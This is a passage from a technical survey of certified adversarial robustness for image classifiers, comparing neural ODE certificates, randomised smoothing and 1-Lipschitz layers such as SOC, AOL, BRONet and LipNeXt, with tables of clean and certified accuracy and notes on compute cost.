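The certificate applies to the exact equation, so a coarse solver can in principle violate it. Suppose the correct class's lead m follows dm/dt = 1 − 20m. The exact solution starts at 0 and rises towards 0.05, but two Euler steps of 0.12 take m to 0.12 and then to −0.048, which gives the wrong label. FI-ODE's f cannot change this sharply. With two classes and a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state, Euler steps of up to 1 cannot overshoot in this way. The argument does not carry over directly to ten classes.

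On MNIST, FI-ODE had a certified accuracy of 95.8% at an l2 radius of 0.1 and 81.7% at 0.2, with 99.4% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it certified 42.3% at 0.141, with 78.3% on clean images. The ablations on CIFAR-10 show where the certificates come from:

| Training | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.1 | 56.9 | 16.8 |
| LyaNet with limited Lipschitz constant | 73.2 | 64.9 | 41.4 |
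| LyaNet with samples focused on the boundary | 82.8 | 74.8 | 0 |
| FI-ODE, with both additions | 78.3 | 67.5 | 42.3 |

The network that did best under attack had no certified images because its Lipschitz constant was unrestricted. Lyapunov training added about 25 points. Focusing the samples on the boundary added only one more once the Lipschitz constant was limited.

FI-ODE's condition is closely related to a barrier function, a standard tool in control theory. A barrier function h is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. Along every trajectory it must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the safe region h can decrease, but the limit on how fast it can decrease shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so a trajectory that starts safe stays safe. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) uses an explicit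 barrier function to keep planned movements inside a safe region.

In a classifier, the correct class's lead over the other classes can serve as the barrier function h. Yang and colleagues learn h instead. A learned function can describe a more complicated safe region, but it requires a proof that the inequality holds at every relevant state, not only at the training samples. The inequality involves f and not the solver, so this kind of proof also applies to the exact flow.

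### Reachable sets and attractors

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) computes a set that contains every state the network can reach from a region of inputs. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final set, no input in the region is misclassified. The paper's tool, NNVODE, extends an existing verifier for ordinary networks, and its benchmarks include classifiers and control systems.

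Zeqiri and colleagues report that this analysis covers the learned dynamics but not the solver, and that the nonlinear examples had fewer than ten dimensions, while the larger ones were linear.

Rotation shows why the shape of the set matters. If a square centred on the origin is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that contains it is √2 times as wide as the square. If that box is then turned and enclosed in the same way, and so on for eight turns in total, the final box is 16 times as wide as the original square, even though the square itself has returned to its starting position. Boxes would therefore suit Hamiltonian networks particularly badly. The tools instead use shapes such as zonotopes, which are sums of line segments and can be rotated exactly. This works well for linear equations, but the tool has to enlarge the set at each nonlinear step, and the excess accumulates.

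Some arguments for robustness also rely on attractors, including a 2024 claim about nmODE, a neural ODE design. If each image has an attractor and the state always reaches it, errors in the state along the way have no lasting effect, but perturbing the image can move the attractor itself. In dx/dt = u − x³, where u is the input, every u has exactly one equilibrium, and all trajectories converge to it. Changing u from 0.001 to −0.001 moves the equilibrium from 0.1 to −0.1, a hundred times the change in the input.

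Jafarpour and colleagues' bound on how far an equilibrium can move requires a positive contraction rate. In the example, the rate drops to zero at x = 0, so the bound does not apply. An attractor alone therefore does not give a certified radius, even with an exact solver.

### Contractive Hamiltonian networks

There seem to be no published certified accuracies for a contractive Hamiltonian classifier. The neural ODE results above are not a substitute, because they don't depend on contraction between starting states. GAINS works with any dynamics for which its bounds stay tight, and FI-ODE starts every image from the same state.

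This gap should be easy to start closing. Zeqiri and colleagues point out that a neural ODE with fixed solver steps can be written out as an ordinary feed-forward network, so existing verifiers apply. Zakwan and colleagues' MNIST networks have between 4 and 12 Euler layers, no deeper than many networks people already try to verify. The certificates might be poor because nobody trained those networks for certification, but they would cover the actual layers.

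Another option makes direct use of the networks' resistance to noise. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most frequent labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the vote is safe for every l2 perturbation up to

(σ/2) (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate too, with a constant that comes from the noise and not from the network. The method treats the network as a black box, so it covers whatever the solver computes.

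Gaussian noise of variance 0.2 has σ ≈ 0.45. If the network gives 90% of an image's noisy copies the same label and the other 10% the runner-up label, the certified radius is about 0.57. The damped Hamiltonian network was far more accurate than the ResNet under this noise, so it looks like a better candidate for smoothing. But accuracy under noise doesn't determine certified accuracy, because the radius depends on how often each image keeps its label. The certificate would apply to the voting classifier rather than to the network itself, and would hold only with a chosen statistical confidence. Computing it would take many runs of the network per image, up to about 100,000.

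### Discrete layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

A discrete network can avoid most of these difficulties. If no layer increases distances, the whole network has Lipschitz constant L ≤ 1, and computing a certificate takes only one forward pass and a subtraction. Several ways to build such layers are closely related to differential equations.

- The convex potential layer is an Euler step of a non-expansive gradient flow, taken at the longest permitted length.
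- SLL changes the convex potential layer by giving each hidden unit its own step size. It computes these from the entries of the weight matrix, without an estimate of the matrix norm.
- AOL is linear. It rescales an arbitrary weight matrix with a similar formula until its norm is at most 1.
- Orthogonal layers, which include SOC, Cayley, LOT and BCOP, preserve all distances.
- The sandwich layer puts an activation function between two matrices and constrains both matrices together.

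SOC and Cayley layers also correspond to ODEs. SOC applies the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution, which is the exact flow of dx/dt = Ax from time 0 to time 1 with A skew-symmetric. This flow is Hamiltonian, and its energy is half the squared length of the state. In practice, SOC approximates the exponential with the first 5 terms of its series during training and the first 12 afterwards. The Cayley transform corresponds to one midpoint-rule step of the same kind of equation. So both the gradient flow and the energy-conserving flow have discrete versions, but the guarantee now applies to the layer.

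Comparing published figures for these layers can be misleading, because the training loss matters as much as the layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists earlier CIFAR-10 results in which the largest AOL and convex potential networks have nearly the same certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255, 64.0% and 64.4%. At 108/255, AOL has 49.0% and the convex potential network 33.0%, but AOL's clean accuracy is 7 points lower. One would expect this pattern from a loss that demands larger margins.

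In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of layer using the same architecture, loss and optimiser. They gave each network 24 hours of training on one A100 graphics processor. They tried four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and used 16 trial runs per setting to choose the learning rate and weight decay.

SOC had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 66.3% at a radius of 36/255, followed by convex potential layers at 65.2%. Prach and colleagues found that layers with a built-in skip connection (SOC, SLL and the convex potential layer) generally did better than the rest. In ODE terms, the skip connection is the x_k in x_k + h f(x_k). LOT is an exception, because it has no skip connection and still beat SLL.

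They also checked whether layers that can shrink distances suffer from vanishing gradients, as Haber and Ruthotto would have predicted, and found no sign of this in AOL, SLL or the convex potential layers. One reason could be that the layers don't shrink distances much. Hu and colleagues note that all three become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. With L fixed at 1, training evidently pushes the layers to preserve distances, which large margins require and which is roughly the opposite of contraction.

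### Recent results and the figures side by side

Two newer networks raised certified accuracy considerably. BRONet (2025) builds orthogonal convolutions from reflections. LipNeXt (January 2026) replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of some channels, which mix information between neighbouring positions, and its optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. When it appeared, LipNeXt had the highest certified accuracies that Hu and colleagues could find at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

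In the table, the layer results on CIFAR-10 and the first two on CIFAR-100 come from Prach and colleagues, each at the size that gave the highest certified accuracy. The sandwich, BRONet and LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues. The sandwich layer has no CIFAR-10 entry because Prach and colleagues did not include it in their main comparison and Hu and colleagues list it only for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. "Generated" means that training also used images from a diffusion model. Only rows with the same dataset, norm and radius are comparable.

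| Dataset | Norm and radius | Classifier | Extra data | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.10 | GAINS | None | 95.5 | 89.0 |
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.20 | GAINS | None | 91.8 | 79.7 |
| FashionMNIST | l-infinity, 0.15 | GAINS | None | 71.5 | 55.0 |
| MNIST | l2, 0.1 | FI-ODE | None | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| MNIST | l2, 0.2 | FI-ODE | None | 99.4 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | FI-ODE | None | 78.3 | 42.3 |
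| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | Convex potential | None | 76.8 | 65.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | SOC (orthogonal) | None | 76.9 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LOT (orthogonal) | None | 76.6 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | BCOP (orthogonal) | None | 74.6 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | Cayley (orthogonal) | None | 74.2 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | AOL | None | 73.7 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | SLL | None | 75.3 | 62.8 |
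| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | BRONet | None | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | None | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | BRONet | Generated | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | Generated | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 36/255 | Convex potential | None | 45.2 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 36/255 | SOC (orthogonal) | None | 47.3 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 36/255 | Sandwich | None | 46.3 | 35.3 |
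| CIFAR-100 | l2, 36/255 | BRONet | None | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | None | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | Generated | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | BRONet | None | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | BRONet | Generated | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | None | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | LipNeXt | None | 41.0 | 22.4 |

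CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where neural ODEs and discrete networks have results at the same norm and radius (36/255 ≈ 0.141). FI-ODE and the convex potential network have similar clean accuracy, but the convex potential network's certified accuracy is 23 points higher. This gap does not show that FI-ODE is more fragile, because its robustness may be harder to prove. FI-ODE's accuracy under attack was 67.5%, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy and slightly above the convex potential network's certified accuracy.

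Comparing the MNIST rows directly would be misleading because they use different norms. A guarantee for l-infinity changes of up to 0.2 also covers all l2 changes of up to 0.2. If both papers scale pixels from 0 to 1, the GAINS network's 79.7% therefore holds at the l2 radius where FI-ODE has 81.7%. The GAINS guarantee also covers some perturbations with an l2 size of up to 5.6, which FI-ODE's certificate does not cover.

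The standard radius for discrete networks is also small. An l2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 0.65 of a grey level. A CIFAR-10 certificate at this radius therefore does not cover a change of one grey level to every value.

Extra data explains a good part of the recent progress. It added nearly 8 points to BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size needs twice as much data as the last.

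Increasing model size has brought modest gains in certified accuracy on ImageNet. LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters and BRONet has 86 million, but LipNeXt leads by 3.6 points when BRONet is trained without generated data and by only half a point when BRONet is trained with it. Still, both models are certified on a 1,000-class dataset, while the certified accuracies for neural ODEs all come from ten-class datasets with images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

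### Compute and memory

Some of the layers take about as much compute as ordinary convolutions, and others take several times as much. A convex potential layer applies two convolutions where a standard layer applies one, and Prach and colleagues found that it trained only slightly more slowly. They estimate that it stores about three times as much intermediate data per layer. SOC applies several convolutions in a row and took about three times as long to train as a standard network, which is a lot of extra training time for one more point of certified accuracy.

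AOL and BCOP can compute their final weights once after training and then run as fast as an ordinary convolution. BCOP is slow to train, though. So are Cayley and LOT, which transform the image into frequencies and handle a separate matrix for each one. The memory for those matrices grows with the image size, and the largest LOT network did not fit on an 80-gigabyte processor. Overall, Prach and colleagues favour convex potential layers. These layers also did best on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where they reached 82.4% certified accuracy at the same radius.

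LipNeXt can be so large because its arithmetic takes less compute. It needs only matrix multiplications and shifts, and it trains with 16-bit numbers. On eight H100 processors, an ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter version and 17.8 minutes for the 2-billion-parameter version. The much smaller BRONet took 10.5 minutes because its frequency calculations need higher precision.

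Lower precision may weaken the proof, however. A certificate for L = 1 assumes exactly orthogonal matrices, but LipNeXt updates them with a shortened series and corrects the accumulated error only once per epoch. If each of its 32 blocks stretched distances by 0.4%, L could reach 1.14, and the safe radii would be about 12% smaller than stated. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. They also describe flaws that a formal verification project found in the reference code of GloRo, an older certified network. The project exploited these flaws to build an MNIST model that the code certified as robust on 98.42% of test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, even though there were many adversarial examples within that radius.

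There are no direct timing comparisons with neural ODEs. Zeqiri and colleagues ran GAINS on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, with a network of two convolutional layers and one neural ODE. The computation their analysis needs grows in proportion to the dimension of the state and slightly faster than the square of the integration time. A tighter method for MonDEQs certified 99% at an l2 radius of 0.1 on MNIST, but Huang and colleagues quote that result for only 100 test images because of the computation it required.
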